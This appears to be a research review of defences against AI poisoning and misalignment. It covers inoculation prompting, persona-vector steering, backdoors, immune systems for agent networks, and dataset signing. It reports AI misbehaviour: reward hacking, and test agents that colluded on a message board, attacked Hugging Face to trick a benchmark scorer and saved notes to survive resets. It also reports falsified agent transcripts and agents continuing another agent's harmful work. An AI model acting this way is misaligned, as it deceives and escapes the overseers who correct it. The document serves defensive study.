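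Asking for a behaviour can prevent a model from learning it because training adjusts the parameters less when the model already expects the text. For each word, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word in the training example. The push to raise that word's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose an English-speaking model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 1%. The push is then 0.99, and over many examples it teaches the model to answer in Spanish. If the added sentence has already raised the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10. The sentence doesn't mention capitals, so the push to learn them stays high.

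Tan and colleagues found some direct support for this account. Instructions that did not describe the unwanted trait gave little protection. In another experiment, they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish almost as well as an explicit instruction. A similar inoculation using a character who wrote in capitals worked less well, so the account is incomplete.

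The more serious use of inoculation is against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice or expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one that contained only unpopular tastes in art and music.

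But the models still wrote insecure code. The instruction had described malice, so it limited how far the fault spread but did not remove it. To prevent the insecure code as well, a developer has to use an instruction that asks for insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used this more direct approach in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs, a form of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task). In the inoculated version, the prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model, even though every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned useful skills such as correct syntax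 without learning to cheat.

The method also reduced flattery in a maths tutor, abusive language in replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. On clean data, the inoculation instructions did not significantly harm the intended skills, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions. A developer who only suspects a fault can therefore use inoculation prompting at fairly low risk.

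Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several instructions on the model before training and picking the one that most strongly elicits the bad behaviour. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated the model was between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against flattery, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much worse.

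Tan and colleagues also tested the method on a backdoor. Their dataset contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Telling the model that it was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token made the trigger largely ineffective. They did not have to name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger was much less effective.

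Inoculation prompting has a great advantage over filtering for a developer with a large dataset, because the developer only has to describe what is wrong with the bad examples instead of finding them. The description still has to be right, and Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful when nobody understands the fault in advance. Describing a backdoor was also easier in this test than it would be in practice, because half of the examples were poisoned and the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

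### When the inoculation becomes a trigger

Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that Anthropic told models during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so a model that finds a way to cheat is likely to keep doing it. The paper also reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that followed from the cheating, by 75–90%. The cheating itself did not necessarily fall by as much.

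The method may also have a weakness, because a model that learns to misbehave when told to may misbehave again whenever something resembles that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 90 harmless questions whose answers all matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. A GPT-4.1 model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the distinctive format of those 90 questions.

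The team then inoculated the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never called itself Hitler in normal use. But the inoculation had created a new backdoor. When the team gave the instruction again, the model called itself Hitler almost every time, far more often than the model without inoculation. Some of the models also used the name when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

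The choice of instruction made a large difference here too. An alternative instruction that mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. Unlike someone searching for an attacker's trigger, a developer knows the inoculation instruction and can test the finished model with it and with variations. But businesses and users write their own instructions, and some that look innocent set off the bad behaviour. For example, models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when instructed to be "maximally truth-seeking".

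Other treatments also leave some misalignment behind. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Asking it to format its answer as Python code raised this to 25%. Tests that contain nothing resembling the bad training data can therefore be badly misleading about whether any of these treatments worked.

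Anthropic's training may reduce the problem because, in reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the inoculation instruction then produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when another model had written the wrong answers. Milder variations of the instruction no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

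Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Including such reasoning in the training examples for DeepSeek-V3.1 cut the rate after the repeated instruction from 18% to 3%. The reasoning probably reinforces the innocent explanation, because it includes a note that the user asked for a wrong answer. But keeping only the empty reasoning markers still cut the rate to 6%, so something about the format also helped.

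Dubiński and colleagues did not run full reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's 75–90% figure comes from tests without the inoculation instruction. It is therefore uncertain how much a commercial model would still misbehave when given that instruction.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025 as a way to inoculate a model without relying on the wording of a prompt. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how it works and compare it with other defences. The developer has a model answer a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. A judge model keeps only the questions where both instructions had the intended effect. If *h*₊ is the average internal activity in a given layer during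 the evil answers and *h*₋ the average during the helpful ones, the persona vector is

*e* = *h*₊ − *h*₋.

During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the layer's normal activity *h* with *h* + α*e*, where α sets the strength of the effect. This gives the model the bad trait without changing its parameters, so the training data pushes the parameters less toward it. After training, the developer stops adding *e*, and the trait should mostly disappear. The developer needs to name the trait and be able to prompt a model into showing it, but doesn't need to know which training examples cause it.

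Kaczér and colleagues compared the methods on datasets of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Steering prevented emergent misalignment very well in ordinary fine-tuning and kept the model's answers coherent. Inoculation prompting worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model but less well on a 7-billion-parameter one. Both methods also made the model less likely to learn the narrow fault. The researchers consider this a drawback because they want customers to be able to fine-tune models for unusual purposes, but it would help anyone trying to keep corrupted advice out.

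In reinforcement learning, adding an evil trait sometimes stopped the model from learning the task at all. Anthropic's success with inoculation prompting suggests that a milder request, such as permission to take shortcuts, can avoid this.

A different defence, which mixes selected good examples into the fine-tuning data, gave the best overall results. To choose the examples, Kaczér and colleagues measured the loss on each candidate answer for an aligned model, *L*₀, and the average loss for several deliberately misaligned ones, *L*₁. They favoured examples with a high value of (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / *L*₀, which the misaligned models predict much less well than the aligned model does. This method requires some models with similar faults, but no description of the fault in the new data. Dubiński and colleagues object that mixing in good data can hide misalignment without removing it, so a developer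 should repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the suspect data.

A persona vector can also help screen data before training. The developer records the model's internal activity on an answer in the dataset and on the model's own answer to the same question. The difference, measured along *e*, indicates how far the example would pull the model towards the trait. The developer can send high-scoring examples to a reviewer or quarantine them. This method applies a probe to training data, and it could catch an example that looks innocent to a judge reading the text.

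Screening training data with vectors would catch only traits that someone has built a vector for. Malice and flattery are good candidates because a model can show them on almost any subject, which makes it easy to collect contrasting answers. A particular false belief is not a trait in this sense. An evil vector would give a low score to the journal article that cited the bixonimania preprints, and the model would still learn about the disease from it.

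## The case for an immune system across many AI agents

Inoculation protects one model at a time, but an agent also takes in what other agents send it. A false claim or unsafe plan in a message becomes part of the agent's context, the text it is working from, and the agent may act on it and pass it on. Supporters of an immune system for agents argue that people cannot read this traffic fast enough to intervene. They want other AI systems to monitor it, warn one another and isolate agents that go wrong, much as Kephart's network did for computer viruses. They don't expect such a system to catch everything, but slowing the spread may be enough to stop one agent's fault from becoming a collective failure.

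### The attack on Hugging Face

A collective failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many were accidentally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat.

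Late on July 8, one of these agents began leaving messages in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk and colleagues report that by the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted information about the benchmark's automatic scorer so they could trick it.

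A person would need about 580 hours to read everything on the board at 30 seconds per item. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents made a number of errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Even so, Wijk and colleagues say that without the agents, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in that time.

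The incident supports the argument about volume better than the argument about speed. The board had been running for more than two days before an agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. Hundreds of other agents joined the attack over the next few hours. An automatic alert on the first night would have given people time to act. The investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that tried. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

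OpenAI had already removed an earlier message board without knowing how quickly another would replace it. The agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the old messages. It restarted its experiments on July 7 with the channel still open, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

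### When an outbreak dies out

A fault keeps spreading if each affected agent converts more than one other agent, on average, before something stops it. If the average is below one, the fault dies out. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. Suppose an affected agent converts 0.5 others in each round of messages, and monitors detect and reset 20% of affected agents per round. An affected agent then stays active for 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average, so *R* is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the fault keeps spreading.

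Faster resets or immunity can bring *R* below 1. With 0.5 conversions per round, the reset rate has to exceed 0.5. If a share *v* of the agents is completely immune, each case causes 2.5 × (1 − *v*) more, which is less than 1 once *v* exceeds 60%. If the protection works in only 80% of the agents that receive it, more than 75% of all agents need to receive it.

Several weak measures can together bring *R* below 1. If operators halve the number of messages between agents, conversions fall to about 0.25 per round, and a reset rate of 0.3 then gives an *R* of 0.83. When *R* is below 1, each new fault affects 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average, including the first, which is six agents in this example.

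A defence can also be useful without ending the outbreak. At the original rates, the number of affected agents grows by 30% per round, so one case becomes 1,000 in about 27 rounds if plenty of agents remain unaffected. Doubling the reset rate to 0.4 leaves *R* at 1.25, so the fault still spreads, but reaching 1,000 cases takes about 73 rounds. If agents can pick up the fault again after a reset, the share of agents affected eventually levels off at 1 − 1/*R*. Doubling the reset rate lowers that share from 60% to 20%.

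These figures assume that agents meet at random and that a reset removes the fault. Neither assumption holds on a message board, because one post can reach every reader and stays up after its author has gone. The agent that started the main board in the OpenAI incident passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Other agents saved notes to the board in case they were reset. An immune system therefore has to quarantine both the affected agent and what it has written.

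### The Agent-Native Immune System

The most detailed design comes from Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*. They want to build the defence into each agent, where it can examine the agent's reasoning and memory, and then link the agents so that they share what they learn. The design has six layers:

- Layer 0 gives each agent an identity backed by its hardware, so that others can detect an impostor.
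- Layer 1 filters inputs and confines risky operations to a sandbox, whatever the agent's own judgement would be.
- Layer 2 applies fast rules, looks for known attacks and compares the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern.
- Layer 3 creates a new defence when an unfamiliar attack appears.
- Layer 4 checks the messages between agents and the chains of trust that connect them.
- Layer 5 distributes a defence developed by one agent to all the others.

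Shen and colleagues use the term "vaccine" for a defence against a particular attack. When an agent meets something that matches the attack, the vaccine gives one of four responses: pass, block, quarantine or alert. Suppose an agent retrieves the journal article that presented bixonimania as a real condition. A pass would let the agent use the article, a block would keep it out, a quarantine would hold it until someone had checked it, and an alert would bring it to someone's attention.

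Rule-based vaccines include lists of permitted tools and limits on who can write to an agent's memory. Engineers can read and easily remove them, but a clever attacker may find a way around the rules. Weight-based vaccines act on the model itself. A steering vector is built much like the persona vectors in preventative steering, but is added while the model is in use to push it away from harmful reasoning. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a large table of existing ones. If the table has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter can replace a full update of 16.8 million numbers with two narrow tables containing about 66,000 in total. This makes it small enough to send easily to other agents, though it only works on agents built on the same model.

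Weight-based vaccines should be harder to defeat with a cleverly worded prompt, but they are harder to build and may interfere with legitimate work. The design therefore includes a simulator that tests each new vaccine on harmless behaviour and rejects any vaccine that blocks too much of it. Approved vaccines carry a signature and an expiry date.

To model an outbreak, Shen and colleagues divide the agents into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*), recovered (*R*, here a group of agents and not the reproduction number) and vaccinated (*V*):

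d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI* + γ*R* − δ*VS*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − σ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = σ*I* − γ*R*

d*V*/d*t* = δ*VS* + η*H* − ω*V*

Here β is the infection rate, σ the recovery rate, γ the rate at which recovered agents lose their resistance, and ω the rate at which vaccine protection wears off. The term δ*VS* represents susceptible agents joining the vaccinated group when they interact with vaccinated ones, and η*H* represents additions to that group from new vaccines.

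The equations contain a mistake. In a fixed population, the four rates of change should add up to zero, because an agent that leaves one group has to join another. Here they add up to η*H* − ω*V*. New vaccines add agents to the vaccinated group without removing them from another, and agents whose protection wears off leave that group without joining another. Subtracting η*H* from the first equation and adding ω*V* to it would fix this. The paper also describes δ as the chance that a vaccinated agent blocks an infection, but in the equations it controls how fast vaccination spreads.

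Shen and colleagues report no experiments. They call the work a conceptual framework and acknowledge that they have not measured its false alarms or response times at scale. They also warn that constant monitoring may be too slow for some uses. The design is a useful list of components, but it provides no evidence that they would work together or that real values of β and σ would put an outbreak below the threshold.

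### How readily agents continue unsafe work

An immune system for a group of agents is only worth building if faults pass between them. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested one step of this process in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical information. In each one, an agent had tools for inspecting the situation, one tool that would do harm, and one that would complete the job safely.

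The researchers ran every scenario in three ways, giving the agent a legitimate task, a direct request for the harmful action, or the unfinished work of another agent that had already accepted the harmful request. They produced the unfinished work using a version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals. The work stopped just before the harmful action took effect, and the only instruction the new agent received was to continue. The researchers used a record that the agent could not alter to check whether it carried out the action. The table shows how often each model did so.

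| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Qwen complied with the direct request almost every time, so inheriting another agent's work made little difference. The other three models were 30 to 45 percentage points more likely to do harm when they inherited the task half finished than when asked directly. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses bad requests could therefore badly underestimate how likely it is to do harm in a group.

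The study does not show an outbreak, because no agent had to find another agent or pass anything on. Wu, Ying and colleagues inserted the unsafe work directly into the new agent's history, along with the original harmful request, so it looked like the agent's own earlier activity. A message from an unknown sender might have less influence. The team also ran each scenario only once per condition. A score of 0 out of 20 on legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, so the study cannot establish how often agents go wrong unprompted.

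Wu, Ying and colleagues caution against estimating *R* from a single handover, because an agent may do harm without passing the plan on, or pass it on without doing harm itself. With that caveat, if an affected agent handed its work to two others, the adoption rates of 40% to 95% in these results would give an *R* between 0.8 and 1.9, a range that includes values below and above the threshold.

GLM-5.3-Flash did harm much less often when the work it inherited was cut short. Given only the first quarter, half or three quarters, it did harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the cut had left a complete action in place. None of the 38 runs in which the cut fell partway through reasoning or ordinary text led to harm. Removing unexecuted actions before one agent hands work to another may be a simple form of quarantine, though the team didn't test it as a defence. DeepSeek did no harm with partial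 histories, but it never completed the task safely because it stalled or left the work unresolved. An absence of harm therefore doesn't mean that an agent has recovered.

Wu, Ying and colleagues also found that supposedly separate agents could reach each other under the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. One agent's software container could read data from another's. Turning off the receiving container's network stopped this, so operators can reduce contact between agents without having to detect anything.

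The OpenAI incident shows how agents join an attack in a more natural setting. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part. Participation was only about 20% before one agent confirmed that the method worked, a jump that would be hard to explain if every agent had acted independently. But the 90% figure is a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond, because most of these agents ran the same internal model and many were already trying to cheat. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations.

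### A cure that spreads between agents

Operators may control only a few of the agents in a network. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether controlling a few is enough. They simulated 128 agents, all using the same small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which can read images and text. In each round, half the agents each sent an image and a question to a random partner from the other half. Each agent kept up to ten images and chose which one to send by searching for the best match to its recent conversations.

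The attack began with one image that the search system ranked highly and that made the model produce harmful text. Agents that received the image stored it and sent it on. Four of the 128 agents, about 3%, acted as defenders. When a defender's own answer looked harmful, the defender made a harmless image that the search system ranked above the infected one. This "cure" then spread through the same conversations as the infection.

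Without defenders, the share of infected agents peaked at 99–100% across four versions of the attack and was still 94–99% in round 50. With four defenders, it peaked at 55–78% and fell to 0–3% by round 50. Sixteen defenders lowered the peak to about 40%. When the attackers adapted their image to the cure, the second outbreak was much smaller than the first.

The cure mainly treated infections rather than preventing them. By round 32, 84–92% of the agents had been infected at least once, compared with 94–100% without the defence. Treating agents after infection might be acceptable if they only talk, but resetting an agent doesn't recover a payment it has already made. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the cure could not restore all the information lost during an outbreak and could make the agents' conversations repetitive.

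The defenders succeeded with a mediocre detector. It prompted the model itself to judge whether an answer was harmful, and was right 84.7% of the time, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. These figures add up to 100%, so the errors appear to be shares of all the test answers, which makes the detector look more reliable than it was. If half the answers were harmful, it missed 25% of them. But infected agents kept sending the image, so a defender had several chances to catch it and needed to succeed only once to start the cure.

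According to the paper's theory, the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. The proof simplifies how agents remember conversations, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of network. Still, their results are direct evidence that a few imperfect monitors can end an outbreak among agents they don't control.

A cure for bixonimania might be a correction that agents retrieve in place of the fake preprints. Making one would be harder than in the simulation, where the Cowpox detector only had to recognise plainly harmful text. Here, the detector would first have to determine that the disease was invented.

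### Attacks on healthy agents

The main objection to an immune system is that it can quarantine healthy agents, much as an autoimmune disease attacks healthy tissue. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are affected and a monitor checks every agent once per round. It has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. That detection rate would be high enough to stop the outbreak in the earlier calculation, but in the first round the monitor would quarantine about 6 affected agents and 20 healthy ones. If its mistakes were independent, a healthy agent would have a 64% chance of being wrongly quarantined at least once over 50 rounds.

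Shen and colleagues would accept a vaccine that blocks up to 1–5% of harmless actions, but agents often need many actions to complete a task. If the vaccine blocked 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 100 of them would have a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption. At 5%, the chance would be below 1%. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when the defence wrongly stops an agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences that limited the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together.

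Requiring several monitors to agree would make quarantine decisions more accurate. Suppose each of three monitors has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and an agent is quarantined only if at least two flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the combined detection rate rises to 78% and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.1%. Monitors built on similar models may well make the same mistakes, which would remove much of this benefit.

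A quarantine can also be partial. The operator could hold a suspect agent's outgoing messages and suspend its access to payments while letting it continue harmless work. A mistaken quarantine would then delay the task rather than end it. The operator would reset the agent only after a further check.

### Turning the defence against its owner

An attacker who took over the monitors could do more damage than one who took over an ordinary agent. The attacker could use them to quarantine any agent that detected the attack, delete the evidence or send a malicious vaccine to every agent in the network. Cowpox's cure changes the behaviour of agents whose owners never installed it, and a harmful "cure" could spread the same way.

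Shen and colleagues propose signatures to stop impostors from distributing vaccines. Some of OpenAI's agents adopted signatures on their own message board after a case of mistaken identity, and at least 19 posted keys for checking who had written a message. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only who sent a vaccine, so a trusted agent that has gone wrong can still sign a harmful one.

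Building the defence into each agent creates another weakness, because the agent may be able to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined falsely recorded what an agent had done. The falsifications they noticed were small tests, and larger ones might have been harder to spot. Wu, Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the monitors' logs and the power to intervene out of the monitored agents' control. This seems wiser than relying on an agent to audit itself, even if an outside monitor sees less of the agent's reasoning.

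A more fundamental objection comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully predict, monitor or control sufficiently advanced AI. Some supporters of immune systems accept this but still defend partial protection. They point out that the body's immune system often fails against new diseases, yet people could hardly survive without it. A monitor doesn't have to predict a new fault if it can detect a change in behaviour soon afterwards. An agent that could deceive one monitor may also find it harder to deceive many different ones.

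The spread calculation supports this reply, since even a defence that misses many cases can bring *R* below 1. It does not justify giving the defence unlimited power, because the harm a captured monitor can do depends on its permissions. A captured monitor that can only raise alerts and temporarily hold messages could disrupt a network, but it couldn't rewrite every agent. Those two powers might also have been enough to interrupt the OpenAI agents' message board on its first night.

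## The case for checks that do not depend on a learned detector

A network operator who distrusts a monitor could use another model to check it, but that model would need checking too, and so would the next. Supporters of checks that are not learned want this chain to end in something a person can inspect, such as a published rule, a record of where a file came from, or a reference work that lists its sources.

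Advocates of checks that do not depend on a learned detector accept using one to find suspect papers, but not to make the final decision. When a classifier flags a paper, the reason is encoded in millions or billions of parameters, so a developer who disagrees has nothing specific to dispute. Anyone can check a rule that flags the paper because its author's university isn't in a register by looking up the university. Two people who apply the rule to the same paper and register also get the same result, while a learned detector's result may change after an update. The detector could also have learned the false claim it is supposed to find.

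### How a dataset can change after publication

The simplest such check uses a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. A developer who has the right hash can therefore check that a copy is unaltered without trusting whoever supplied it.

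Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed why datasets need this protection. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Developers download the images later, sometimes years later, and the content at each address can change in the meantime. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and put a different image at the old address.

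The researchers checked which domains in ten such datasets had expired and were for sale, then ranked them by how many images each dollar would buy. For each dataset, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000. Tests on a private copy suggested that an attacker might need far fewer, because replacing 1,000 images made a model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. However, the team had picked those images for their captions, and buying the domains that hosted them would have cost up to $1,000.

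Carlini and colleagues tested the attack without poisoning any public data. They bought a few of the expired domains, served error messages from them and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

The proposed remedy is for the maintainer to publish a hash of each image along with its address. The developer's download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the list of hashes is sound. Six of the ten datasets adopted it.

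A hash check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, mostly because someone had resized or recompressed them. Looser hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can fool them.

A hash check also can't detect content that was false from the start. If somebody had hashed the bixonimania preprints on the day they appeared, every later copy would have passed. General web crawls are a further problem because they have no trusted earlier version to compare with.

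Carlini and colleagues suggest a check for Wikipedia that needs no hash. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which can preserve vandalism that editors remove soon afterwards. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut what remains by a factor of five. The delay would not help against a careful hoax that no editor noticed.

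### Signing models and their training data

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that lists the hash of every file in a release, which can include datasets, and covers the whole list with one signature. NVIDIA has used the standard since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted it too.

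*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim identifies the exact files, a provenance claim describes how they were made and from what, and a property claim states something about the result, such as a test score. A publisher could truthfully sign all three for a medical chatbot that recommends treatment for bixonimania, because the files could be intact, the list of training data complete and the exam score real.

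CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's quality. Users decide whose claims to trust, and they can withdraw that trust from anyone who signs a false claim. This means checking who vouches for a document instead of whether it is true, which is often easier. It works less well for the open web, where the developer does not know most authors.

Signing is much less developed for training data than for finished models. CoSAI expects the same approach to work for datasets once the software exists, and *Sentry* (2025) proposes a scheme for authenticating both. Maruseac and colleagues left the sources of training data for a later version of their standard. Sharif proposed a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer in a 2026 submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharif writes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common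 formats for recording a model's history, provide no cryptographic verification.

Most publishers of open models don't name their training data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined the records of about 152,000 Hugging Face models, which were those with at least one like and the models they descended from. They could link only 26% of these to a training dataset. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names matched nothing they could find. Even when a publisher declares a dataset, there is only the publisher's word for it unless someone has verified it.

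A signature on the original model may also not cover the file that people run. Many users download a quantized version, which a third party has compressed by storing each parameter less precisely. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the files for an outsider to rebuild them exactly from the original and compare the hashes. The file format has no place to record the software settings used.

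This gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai took eight files from four of the collections, supplied the missing settings themselves, and rebuilt seven of the files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. But a perfect match shows only that the third party compressed the model honestly. If the original has a backdoor, the rebuilt copy probably has it too.

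Provenance records help most after someone has discovered a falsehood. When Cureus retracted its article on bixonimania, a developer with a hash for every training document could have quickly found any exact copies and listed the models trained on them. No detector would have had to judge the article. The search would have missed reworded copies, but these would have been easier to look for once the claim was known.

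For this reason, Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require such records when somebody creates a dataset or model, not only when they deploy it. He wants users to know where their data came from, how much confidence it deserves and what to do when that confidence proves misplaced, though he doesn't expect anyone to trust their data completely.

### A reference for medical claims

Checking whether a claim is true requires something to compare it with. The best-known attempt to do this for poisoned medical text is in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine. The team trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on the Pile, a public text collection, after fabricated medical articles replaced part of the data. People then judged whether hundreds of passages written by the models were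 harmful.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The attack needed only 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that at this level of poisoning, more than 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information. Small models also make medical errors without poisoning, so the increase is a more useful measure of the attack's effect than the total error rate.

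TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Meta's much larger LLaMA 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the amount of poison has to grow with the training set. Souly and colleagues later found that this isn't true for backdoors, but it may still be true for false facts, because a lie about vaccines has to outweigh the accurate text about them, whereas a made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the data.

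Alber and colleagues found that poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on several standard sets of medical questions, including questions from professional exams. A broad exam has few questions on any one subject, so a model can learn a dangerous falsehood about vaccines with little effect on its score. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that hospitals should not use benchmark scores as their main sign of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their answers with medical knowledge bases.

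The researchers also tried three common remedies. They told the models to follow the best evidence, gave them relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million medical papers, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial assistant.

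What did catch most of the harmful passages was comparison with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The team used a graph called BIOS, with 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets. The screen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a passage and turns each medical claim into a triplet.
2. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of medical papers, matches the terms in the claim to terms in the graph. For example, it can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma".
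3. A program looks up the resulting triplet in the graph and rejects the claim if it isn't there.
4. If the claim was a negative one, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the result.

Models therefore handle much of the process, and only the lookup is a fixed check. An algorithm compiled the graph itself from medical papers. The researchers also tried the UMLS, a more closely supervised reference work maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. It was much less useful here because it covered too little. It recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships, mainly because it lists synonyms and few other kinds of relationship.

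NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, emphasises that the screen detected 91.9% of harmful passages. The paper's supplement also gives a precision of 80.3%, an F1 score of 85.7% and an accuracy of 78.1%. It does not give a false alarm rate, but readers can calculate one from these figures.

Let *s* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 0.081*s* and wrongly flagged 0.919*s* × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225*s*. These errors total 0.306*s*, which must equal the 21.9% of passages the screen got wrong. So about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

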